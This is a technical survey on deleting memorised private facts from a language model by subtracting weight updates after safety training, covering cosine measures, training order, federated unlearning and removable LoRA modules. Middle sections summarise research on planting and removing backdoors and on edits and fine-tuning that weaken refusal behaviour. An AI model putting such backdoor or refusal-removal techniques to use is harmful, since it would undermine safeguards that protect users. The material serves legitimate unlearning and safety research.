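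The LessWrong correction gives similar evidence. It tests removal by retraining the model on some of the deleted facts and checking whether the model then recalls the others. After an error in a set of random name–birthday pairs was corrected, retraining no longer recovered the pairs. It still recovered facts from all three datasets that the models had learned in pre-training. The correction warns that tests with synthetic fine-tuned facts may overstate how well removal works, though it reports this for only one dataset.

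Sweeney's test is fairly realistic for the company's project codes, which are also random strings added by fine-tuning. It is less informative about private facts that connect to what the model already knows, such as a person's medical history. The trials with structured secrets are slightly closer to such cases. The two-coefficient edit beat plain subtraction in all five trials, but the secrets were still synthetic.

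Sweeney did not test whether an attacker could recover the codes by retraining the edited model or by crafting prompts. An AUC near 0.5 shows that the model no longer ranks the true codes above decoys when a tester asks in the expected way. A stronger attack could reveal differences between plain subtraction and the two-coefficient edit that this score misses, in either direction. The edit with γ = −0.5, for example, puts back half of the estimated carried direction while subtracting more of the original update, since

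−λu + ½r̂ = −(λ + ½)u + ½p̂

The results give no evidence that this brings the codes back, but it is a reason to test the edited models against attacks before relying on them.

All of these results come from a single author at a company, and no independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. Replication would be cheap, since Sweeney spent about $60 to $80 on cloud computing for the main experiments, the baselines and the new trials combined. Sweeney released the code generators and result summaries but withheld the trained models because they may contain the memorised codes.

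The nearest later test, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (August 2026), subtracts task vectors from robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one detailed comparison, subtraction and the four other removal methods tested each reduced the target skill to no successes in 20 attempts. But across five pairs of skills, subtraction removed one skill while sparing the other in only two pairs, both of which had skills that were clearly separable in behaviour. The vectors came from separate policies, each trained on a single skill, rather than from an earlier stage of the same model's training, so subtraction can damage other skills even without later safety training.

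## Weight measurements before and after further training

Sweeney doesn't report how far safety training turned the memory update. Other researchers have compared the weight changes from different training runs and found that most are nearly perpendicular to each other. This doesn't imply that later training leaves an earlier update alone, or that the company can subtract that update safely.

These comparisons usually report a cosine, which is the dot product of two updates divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine between the memory update and the later safety update shows whether safety training moved the model forwards or backwards along the memory update. The error of plain subtraction is the difference between the safety update learned with the memory and the one learned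 without it, but this cosine uses only the update learned with the memory.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how misleading this can be. Its safety loss is ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − 1)², its memory update is u = (1, 0), and we train it by gradient descent with small steps until the loss is practically zero.

| | Start of safety training | End | Safety update |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the memory | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
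| Without the memory | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The cosine between u and the safety update (0, 1) is exactly zero. But subtracting u from the final model gives (0, 1), which is the full length of u away from the never-taught model. Safety training had already brought the taught and never-taught models to the same point, so there was no difference between them for the subtraction to remove.

A high cosine can also mislead. If the safety gradient were the same everywhere, both runs might move by (2, 0), giving a cosine of 1 even though subtraction would be exact. More generally, the part of the carried difference that no λ can remove is perpendicular to u by definition, so it adds nothing to the dot product with u.

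### Updates from successive stages

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, search, online retail service and instruction following, in that order. They isolated the weight change that reinforcement learning made in each stage. The cosine between any two of these four changes was at most 0.004 in absolute value. Small cosines are normal in a model this large, since two random directions among 8 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001.

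The stages still interfered with each other. The table gives the model's scores in percent after each one.

| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Retail service | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Retail service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

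Retail training removed almost all the gains in mathematics and search. Instruction training then restored much of the search score, even though it included no search training. Nearly perpendicular weight updates can therefore damage or restore an earlier skill.

Comparing each of the same checkpoints with the base model gives a very different result. The total change after retail training and the total change after instruction training have a cosine of 0.98, because the second total includes the first. If instruction training had added a perpendicular change a fifth as long as the first total, the cosine would be 1/√(1 + 0.2²), or 0.98.

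The mathematics change has a cosine of 0.08 with both of the later totals. Wang and colleagues conclude that later training rotated the mathematics direction almost entirely away. Much of the drop may instead reflect length, because even an intact mathematics update would have a low cosine with the total if later stages added much longer perpendicular changes. The mathematics and search totals have a cosine of 0.22, and the search and retail totals about 0.57. If every stage's change were perpendicular to those before it, the cosine between mathematics and retail would be 0.22 × 0.57, or about 0.13, so only the gap between 0.13 and 0.08 needs another explanation. A company that compares its memory and safety updates should therefore use the change from each stage alone.

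A low cosine between two updates doesn't show that they do different things. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) mostly compares separate runs that start from the same model. Updates learned from instructions, Wikipedia text and code had cosines between 0.003 and 0.006. But when Altaf repeated the instruction training with a new seed and a new sample of the same dataset, the two instruction updates had a cosine of only 0.19 on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.42 on the smaller SmolLM2.

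Two updates of equal length with a cosine of 0.19 between them differ by about 1.27 times that length. If the company trained the never-taught model with a different seed and data sample, the two safety updates could differ by more than the length of either one, even if the memory had no effect. Sweeney's comparison therefore keeps the data, order and seed the same.

Altaf also compared the 16 strongest directions in each weight matrix's update. On the Qwen model, updates from training on instructions, Wikipedia text and code shared about a fifth of this space, compared with 4% for random directions. So the updates use some of the same directions even though their cosines are close to zero. But this overlap measure ignores sign, so reversing an update would not change its score.

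### One later stage, two starting points

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct solutions to math problems. The "drilled" adapter saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" adapter saw 4,480 solutions once each. With either adapter, the model then solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained each adapter further on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

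After 60 updates on these instructions, the drilled model had lost 13.1 percentage points more than the once-trained model. The cosines do not reflect this difference. The cosine between the later change and the reasoning update was between −0.02 and −0.06 for every model and later stage measured. If the later change is half as long as the reasoning update, a cosine of −0.06 means that it cancels about 3% of the reasoning update.

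Those 60 updates moved the drilled weights by 1.31% of their overall length and the once-trained weights by 0.53%. Sheikh doesn't use these figures to test subtraction, but they set a lower limit on its error. Let u be the difference between the two models before the instruction stage. Subtracting u from the drilled model after that stage, with λ = 1, would miss the once-trained model by exactly the difference between the two models' later updates.

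That difference must be at least 1.31 − 0.53 = 0.78% of the weights' length. Reasoning training had moved the drilled weights 2.40% from the base model and the once-trained weights 0.69%, so u was at most 2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09% long. Plain subtraction would therefore miss by at least a quarter of the length of u. A different λ might reduce the error, because lengths alone don't show whether u changed direction or only stretched. Also, u here is the difference between two ways of learning a skill, rather than a set of private facts.

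Sheikh suggests that the drilled weights moved further because a training step in one of LoRA's two thin matrices changes their product in proportion to the size of the other matrix. One matrix was about twice as large in the drilled adapter as in the once-trained one. When Sheikh merged the adapters into the frozen weights and started new ones, later training moved the two models almost equally far, with a ratio of at most 1.05.

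The company could do the same by merging the memory's adapter before safety training and giving the safety stage a new one. This would remove one way the memory affects the safety update. But the two safety updates could still point in different directions. In a harsher instruction stage, the drilled model lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one even with a new adapter.

### Early steps and later steps

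A single cosine for a whole stage can also hide a brief conflict at its start. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a model first learned facts about 100,000 invented people, then learned to answer questions about them. In the next stage, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

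Zheng and colleagues measured the angles between the spaces that different weight updates occupied. The first 150 steps moved the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training, and later steps moved them in a clearly different one. Like Altaf's overlap, these angles don't distinguish continuing an update from undoing it. But Zheng and colleagues also found that the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions during the early steps, so they conclude that those steps undid the original training.

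Fine-tuning ran for 62,500 steps, so the conflict took up about 0.2% of the stage. If most of the weight change happens in the later steps, those steps will also largely determine a cosine calculated for the whole stage. The company could save checkpoints early in safety training and compare the weight change over the first steps with the memory update.

The first 150 steps seem to have damaged the model's way of answering rather than its knowledge. When the researchers briefly retrained it on half the original questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Early safety training might similarly stop a model from reciting the project codes while leaving them in its weights.

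### Edits that stay in the weights while behaviour changes

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the earlier weight change is an edit calculated directly, without training. One edit made models refuse less often, and another made their answers shorter. The researchers applied each edit to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the edited models further in 20 runs, using either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning against a reward model.

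Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, although only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning removed 2%. The results varied widely by model. After supervised fine-tuning, SOLAR-10.7B refused as often as it had before the edit, while Llama-3-8B retained 56% of the effect.

Further training barely changed the edits. One measure compares the strength of the weights along the edited direction before the edit, after it and after further training. Across all 20 runs, further training restored an average of 0.4% of the strength that the edit had changed, and 1.0% for the refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning. On a second measure, which compares the complete weight changes, further training never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit. The amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with the strength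 restored (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

Relative to the original weights, further training produced changes along the edited direction that were on average 2.9 times as large as those along random directions. But the pattern of these changes had little in common with the weights that the edit had altered. The mean cosine was 0.071 in the six runs where Glass and colleagues could compare the two directly. They suggest that the models recovered the behaviour by other routes, which they did not trace.

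They also gave the same supervised fine-tuning to unedited models, so the average refusal rates can be compared with and without the edit.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 90% | 94% |
| With the edit | 6% | 61% |

The same training raised the refusal rate by 4 points in the unedited models and by 55 points in the edited ones. Part of this difference arises because a model that already refuses 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Still, the training probably made changes to the edited models that weren't necessary in the unedited ones.

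Almost all of the edit is still in the weights, so subtracting its saved weight change would remove it but leave the changes that compensated for it. The resulting model might refuse more often than one that never had the edit, though this has not been tested on edited models. The earlier two-weight example overshot in the same way when the safety target was −2.

The effect of safety training can also depend on earlier training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model that has lost some of its safety behaviour relearns it much faster than it first learned it. If the company's model had some refusal training before the memory stage, a small safety update might restore its refusals.

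The size of a weight change also predicts behaviour poorly. Altaf added random changes to a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, matching the size of the change from its developer's post-training. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The post-training change produced a working assistant that scored 64.5% in its own prompt format.

### Shared directions for safety

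If refusals depended on a small set of directions that nothing else used, the company could protect those directions when it subtracted the memory. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They identified the strongest directions in the weight changes from alignment or safety training. They then fine-tuned the models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions.

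Ponkshe and colleagues found that neither the updates that improved mathematics nor those that increased harmfulness were especially concentrated along the safety directions. But in both cases, the part of the update that did lie along those directions had a stronger effect than equally large parts along random ones. They also trained models on a mixture containing 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and mathematical ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. They conclude that the safety directions reflect general learning rather than safety alone.

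Poppi and Lukas (2026) argue in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* that models lose their alignment in a consistent way. They propose that when harmless fine-tuning partly undoes earlier behaviour, the weights drift back along a persistent direction set by large early training changes.

The two positions are compatible, because a direction can recur whenever later training weakens alignment and also affect mathematics, style and much else. Many kinds of fine-tuning could disturb a direction that affects many abilities. The positions differ more on remedies, because blocking movement along such a direction might protect refusals but also prevent useful learning.

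A shared drift affects plain subtraction only if the memory changes it. If safety training moves the weights equally far along the drift direction with and without the codes, subtracting one safety update from the other cancels the movement. But if the memory stage moved the weights back along that direction, safety training may have to move them farther forward, and the two movements would not cancel.

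### Measuring the turn directly

In 2024, Belrose and Scherlis computed the full derivative of a small digit classifier's final weights with respect to its starting weights, but nobody appears to have done this for a language model. Later studies by Kwok and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Speck and Shepard used much larger networks, but mainly measured how far apart two runs ended up. They didn't establish whether the difference between the runs' weights kept its original direction.

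Answering that question for one memory doesn't require the whole derivative. Let d = θ_AMS − θ_AS be the difference between the final model and the never-taught one, and let φ be the angle between d and the memory update u. Then

best λ = ‖d‖ cos φ / ‖u‖

smallest possible error = ‖d‖ sin φ

These formulas are exact because d includes everything that the first-order approximation leaves out. In the earlier two-weight example with gradient descent, the angle is about 31 degrees, so the smallest error is 51% of the length of d. The smallest error would be 17% at 10 degrees and 87% at 60 degrees.

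A useful control would be to add a random vector with the same length as u to θ_A and start another safety run from there. This would show whether safety training rotates the memory more than an arbitrary weight change of the same size.

Rounding can distort these measurements when the updates are small. Many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three decimal digits. When Altaf first trained models with weights in this format, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, because most steps were too small to register. Even in the released OLMo 2 model, 39% of the weights had the same stored value before and after preference training. To measure d reliably, the company would need to train and save all its checkpoints at higher precision.

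## Deletion tests in other training sequences

Researchers were subtracting parts of a model's training history before the term "task vector" existed. They began in 2020 with single batches of images and later tried subtracting one participant's share of joint training, whole training stages and hidden backdoors. These tests show how the error left after subtraction depends on the amount of later training, its order, and how much it has in common with the deleted material. None of the tests involved teaching a model private facts, training it to refuse questions about them and then subtracting the facts.

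### Undoing stored batch updates

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, saved the weight change from each training batch and a list of the examples in it. To delete an example, they subtracted the changes from every batch that had contained it. They explained that this is inexact because each update depends on the weights left by earlier ones. If a model trains on three batches and someone subtracts the second update, the result differs from training on only the first and third. The company faces the same problem, with the memory stage as the second batch and safety training as the third.

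Graves and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, they used an attack that guesses which images a model was trained on. It identified 97.5% of the images to be deleted before the subtraction and none afterwards. The model stayed accurate when they undid at most 1% of the batches, but accuracy fell quickly beyond that. In one test they undid about 6%, and accuracy on the other classes dropped, but a little more training restored it. Later updates account for only part of this damage, because each batch also contained images they wanted to keep, and undoing it removed what the model had learned from those too.

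The baseline was the original model trained further on the remaining data, not a model that had never trained on the deleted images, so the results can't show how close the edited model came to a correct removal. A detection rate of zero may even be lower than a correct removal would produce, because attacks that try to detect training images usually flag some images the model never trained on.

*Unrolling SGD* made the missing comparison a year later by training image classifiers with and without one early batch. The distance between the edited and retrained weights grew with the number of training steps after that batch, both for amnesiac unlearning and for a cheaper method that adds back a single gradient. The training map explains this growth. For gradient descent with K later steps, the leading part of the carried difference is

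r ≈ −η(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_K)u

so every later step contributes another term.

The paper also derived an estimate of the error that doesn't require a retrained model. At a fixed learning rate, it is proportional to

σ(t − 1)‖w_t − w₀‖

where t is the number of steps, σ is the average over those steps of the largest curvature, and the last factor is the distance the weights travelled. For amnesiac unlearning, this estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true error on one image dataset and 0.81 on another. By this estimate, plain subtraction should leave a smaller error after a short safety run that barely moves the weights.

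A trainer can also reduce the error in advance. In a test on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, a penalty that kept the weights nearer their starting point reduced the distance to the retrained model from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. With image classifiers, the penalty reduced the distance less and lowered accuracy more. The company would have to apply the penalty during safety training, before anyone asked for a deletion. The experiments used gradient descent without momentum, so the estimate may be less accurate for models trained with AdamW.

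After amnesiac unlearning, the correlation between distance in weights and a score for the risk of membership attacks was −0.29 on one dataset and −0.02 on the other, so a smaller distance did not mean less leakage.

### Subtracting one participant's updates

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a server, which combines them. The method in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* (2022) removes a participant's contributions by subtracting all the updates that participant sent. But the other participants computed their updates from a shared model that already contained those contributions, so the subtraction leaves an error that builds up over the rounds.

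The method repairs the damage by distillation, which trains the edited model to reproduce the original model's outputs. *Streamlined Federated Unlearning* (2024), which proposes a competing method, describes the repair as necessary because the subtraction degrades performance. A later version, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reports that subtraction and distillation together completely removed backdoors while maintaining performance. It is hard to tell from that result how well subtraction works by itself.

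Distillation suits backdoors because the original model behaves normally on inputs that don't trigger the backdoor, so the edited model can safely copy those outputs. The company's case is harder because the codes influenced the unedited model's answers about the projects, and repairing the refusals by copying those answers would copy that influence too. Perfect copying would give a refusal closure of 0, the unedited model's own score. This could still improve on a subtraction that had weakened refusals, but it would not produce the never-taught model.

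### The same stages in different orders

When a company deletes a whole training stage, the outcome can depend on where in the sequence that stage came. Yu and colleagues conclude from the linear model described earlier that no removal method can always match retraining if it uses only gradients on the data to be deleted and ignores training order. Two histories that differ only in when the deleted stage came are identical without it, so both edited models should match the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues measure how closely they match by the mean squared difference in predictions, with ε as the largest acceptable value. If the two edited models differ from each other by more than 4ε, at least one of them must differ from the retrained model by more than ε.

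Yu and colleagues' main experiment used five Llama and Qwen models. Each model learned to follow instructions, then the TOFU facts about invented authors, then how to solve mathematics problems. Another stage taught it to refuse unsafe requests, and they tried this stage at each of the four possible positions in the sequence. They then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version. Unlike the company, they wanted to remove the refusals and keep the facts.

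The table shows how gradient ascent affected two of the models. The first figure for each is the fall in the average log-probability of refusing. The second is the size of the change in the average log-probability of the correct answers about the authors, calculated from the published scores.

| Position of refusal training | Llama 8B: fall in refusals | Llama 8B: change in facts | Qwen 1.5B: fall in refusals | Qwen 1.5B: change in facts |
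|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.50 | 5.33 | 1.56 |
| Between instructions and facts | 7.20 | 1.15 | 10.08 | 2.92 |
| Between facts and mathematics | 8.22 | 3.07 | 8.14 | 3.37 |
| Last | 2.92 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.57 |

Refusals were usually hardest to remove when the model had only just learned them. This was true in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions used SimNPO. A stage that resists gradient ascent may still be easy to remove by plain subtraction. If refusal training came last, subtracting its saved weight change would restore the previous checkpoint exactly. Errors would appear only if other stages had followed.

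The third row is closest to the company's situation, because refusal training came directly after the facts. With gradient ascent, this position changed the facts most in all five models. Stronger removal doesn't fully explain this, since in three of the five models refusals fell further when refusal training came at another position. Facts and refusals learned one after the other may be especially hard to separate, although these prompts had no subject in common and the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

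The change in accuracy on school mathematics problems after gradient ascent also varied between positions, by up to 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 28 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some pairs of Llama models made nearly identical predictions on both the refusal data and the other data before removal, then diverged once it began. The company therefore can't judge from the current model's answers alone how a removal will turn out.

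In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts. They trained it on the three kinds of answer in all six orders, then used gradient ascent against one of the compliant wordings. Both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal in two of the orders, but only the targeted wording did in the other four. A test that checks for a project code in only one form could miss this kind of incomplete removal.

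Yu and colleagues set out to show that the edited models diverge, not to find which one ends up closest to a retrained model. Their results show that training order matters, but not how large the error is for any particular order.

### Backdoors and separable behaviour

Subtraction has worked best on backdoors in image classifiers. To plant one, an attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one chosen class. The model then classifies ordinary images normally but assigns any image with the trigger to that class. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) removed backdoors from CLIP models. They first strengthened the backdoor by fine-tuning the compromised model on 2,000 images with the trigger, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original compromised model.

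The tests covered three datasets and three kinds of trigger: a small patch, noise over the whole image and a slight warping. Before the edit, the attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, the average success rate was at most 2% for every combination of dataset and trigger. The models kept 95% to 99% of their accuracy on ordinary images. With the warping trigger on ImageNet, for example, attack success fell from 99.9% to zero and ordinary accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.8%.

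Two features of this test favour subtraction. First, the trigger marks exactly which inputs the behaviour applies to, and Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the weight changes for triggered and ordinary images had largely separate effects on the model's predictions. Second, they measured the vector on the current compromised model, whereas the company's Δ_M dates from before safety training. The attacker had mixed the triggered images into a single round of fine-tuning, so the experiment does not test whether subtraction works after a later training stage.

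The company could try the same approach by fine-tuning the final model on the codes again and subtracting the new weight change. It would have to keep a copy of the codes to delete them from the model. The final model also refuses questions about the projects, so the fine-tuning would have to teach it to stop refusing as well as to state the codes. Subtracting the change could then make it refuse more strongly than the model that was never taught the codes.

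*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) also estimates a vector for corrupted training data and subtracts it. In its poisoned-image experiments, further training on clean data changed the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the estimated trigger vector. The paper interprets this as evidence that clean examples alone don't reveal how to remove the trigger. Safety training on unrelated prompts might likewise leave the codes largely untouched, although a nearly perpendicular weight change wouldn't prove this.

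Low attack success doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search for new patterns that activate the same backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned each compromised model to correctly classify images with one of these patterns. On a dataset of ten image classes, the pattern still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three kinds of backdoor. The result doesn't contradict Abdelraheem and colleagues, because it involved fine-tuning rather than subtraction, but it shows why a tester should look for triggers other than the original one. For the project codes, the equivalent would be asking for a code in unfamiliar ways.

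Negation was less precise on text in the TOFU test by Cai and colleagues, where questions about different authors look alike and no trigger separates the ones to forget from the ones to keep.

### Facts learned together with others

A company that trained the codes into its model along with other material has no separate Δ_M to subtract. Tang and colleagues address this case by estimating which part of the total weight change came from the material to be forgotten. Their method relies on the fact that when a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, each gradient descent update to that matrix is a combination of those inputs. They run the model on the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept, and find the main directions of each layer's inputs for each dataset.

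For each layer, they then choose the part to subtract, τ_F, by minimising

‖(τ − τ_F)P_F‖² + λ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

where τ is the layer's total weight change, and P_F and P_R project onto the input directions of the forgotten and retained data. The first term favours removing everything along the forgotten directions. The second penalises changes along the retained directions, and the third keeps the edit small. In this formula, λ sets the strength of the protection for retained data and is not the multiple used in plain subtraction.

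A single forgotten direction shows how the terms balance. If c measures its overlap with the retained directions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap, the best edit subtracts this fraction of the weight change along it:

1 / (1 + γ + λc²)

With γ = 0 and λ = 3, the edit removes all of the change along a direction that only the forgotten data use, but just a quarter of the change along a fully shared direction.

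Tang and colleagues tested the method mainly on removing whole classes from image classifiers. They scored each edited model by how closely its accuracies matched those of a retrained model. By this score, their method beat a baseline with a similar running time by up to about 24%, and slower baselines by up to about 18%. They also report a preliminary test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The method doesn't work for randomly chosen individual records, because the inputs for such records have no directions of their own. A different score, calculated before the edit, can help predict this failure.

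Whether project codes are separable in this sense may depend on how many of them the request covers. All 64 codes have the same format and answer the same kind of question, so the model may process them in a recognisable way. A single owner's code is closer to a random record, and removing it while keeping the other 63 would be much harder.

The method was not designed to correct for later safety training, and it probably would not. Under gradient descent, both safety updates are combinations of inputs from the refusal prompts, so the difference between them, which is the error of plain subtraction, is too. But the company would count the refusal prompts as data to keep, so the second term would discourage changes along those same directions. The edit would preserve the refusals as they are, including any effect the memory had on them. This reasoning is only approximate for AdamW, which scales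 each weight's step separately.

### Memories in removable modules

A developer can also avoid mixing the memory into the model's main weights in the first place. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compares changing a model's own weights with training a separate module, such as a LoRA adapter, while the main weights stay frozen. Removing the module restores the original model. Konduru measures this with a recoverability factor:

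RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, adapted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. RF is 1 if removal fully restores the original behaviour and 0 if it restores none of it.

On Qwen models, unloading the module gave an RF of 1 and left a divergence below one in a million. For direct changes to the weights, Konduru reports an RF of 0 in one comparison. Another comparison in the same paper gives 30%, 40% and 10% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the paper does not explain why these figures differ from the zero.

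The zero follows from the experiment's design, because Konduru kept no copy of the original weights for the direct changes. There was nothing to subtract, so the "restored" model was the same as the altered one. Subtracting a saved update straight after the change would also have given an RF of 1, apart from rounding. The experiment therefore compares having a record of the change with not having one. A removable module such as a LoRA adapter is one such record, and unloading the adapter is the same operation as subtracting its matrix product from the combined weights.

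RF also uses the wrong reference model for the company. It compares the restored model with the original one, which in the company's case has had no refusal training, so a model with an RF of 1 would have lost its refusals along with the codes. A suitable version would compare the edited model with the never-taught model.

Konduru's experiments include no later safety training, but the exact identity predicts what would happen. Let M be the module's contribution to the weights, and suppose the company trains refusals into the main weights while the frozen module is attached. Unloading the module then gives

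θ_A + M + Δ_S(attached) − M = θ_A + Δ_S(attached)

The never-taught model is θ_A + Δ_S(detached), so the error is

Δ_S(attached) − Δ_S(detached)

Unloading the module leaves an error of the same form as plain subtraction at λ = 1. It removes all of the memory's own weights, but the safety update still reflects the memory's presence. If safety training also changes the module, unloading it deletes part of that training too.

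The leftover difference could even reveal information about the codes. While the module is attached, it makes the true codes likely, and refusal training may lower their probabilities. If the main weights still lower those probabilities after the company unloads the module, the true codes could rank below the decoys, which would be leakage as measured by the calibrated secret AUC.

### Safety training with the module detached

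The company can remove this error by detaching the module during safety training and reattaching it afterwards. Unloading the module then recovers exactly the weights of the never-taught model. However, users talk to the model with the memory attached, and the refusals were never trained in that configuration.

The earlier two-weight example shows the trade-off. The module contributes (1, 0), safety training takes two steps of gradient descent, and the safety target is x + y = 2 or x + y = −2.

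| Module during safety training | Safety target | Safety loss with memory attached | Safety loss after unloading | Distance from never-taught model after unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 2 | 0.016 | 0.391 | 0.530 |
| Detached | 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Attached | −2 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.530 |
| Detached | −2 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0 |

Detached training always makes removal exact, but the safety loss is higher while the memory is attached. In this example, it is four times as high as after attached training, whichever target applies. The company's model could reliably refuse questions about the projects until someone attaches the module with the codes. The module might also recall the codes less reliably, because the company trained it on θ_A and now attaches it to θ_AS.

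A third arrangement would avoid both problems but require an extra training run. The company would first train refusals into the main weights with the memory detached. It would then attach the memory, freeze everything trained so far and train a second module to correct the refusals. To fulfill a deletion request, it would unload both modules, leaving θ_AS. However, each correction is specific to one memory, so a company with many separately deletable memories would need a correction for each, and perhaps for each combination attached at the same time.

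Both detached arrangements also require safety data for the main weights that do not depend on the memory. Some safety training uses answers that the model generates itself. If the model generated them with the memory attached, the data could carry the memory's influence into the main weights even if the memory was detached during training. The company would have to detach the memory when generating these data too, and use answers generated with the memory attached only to train the second module.
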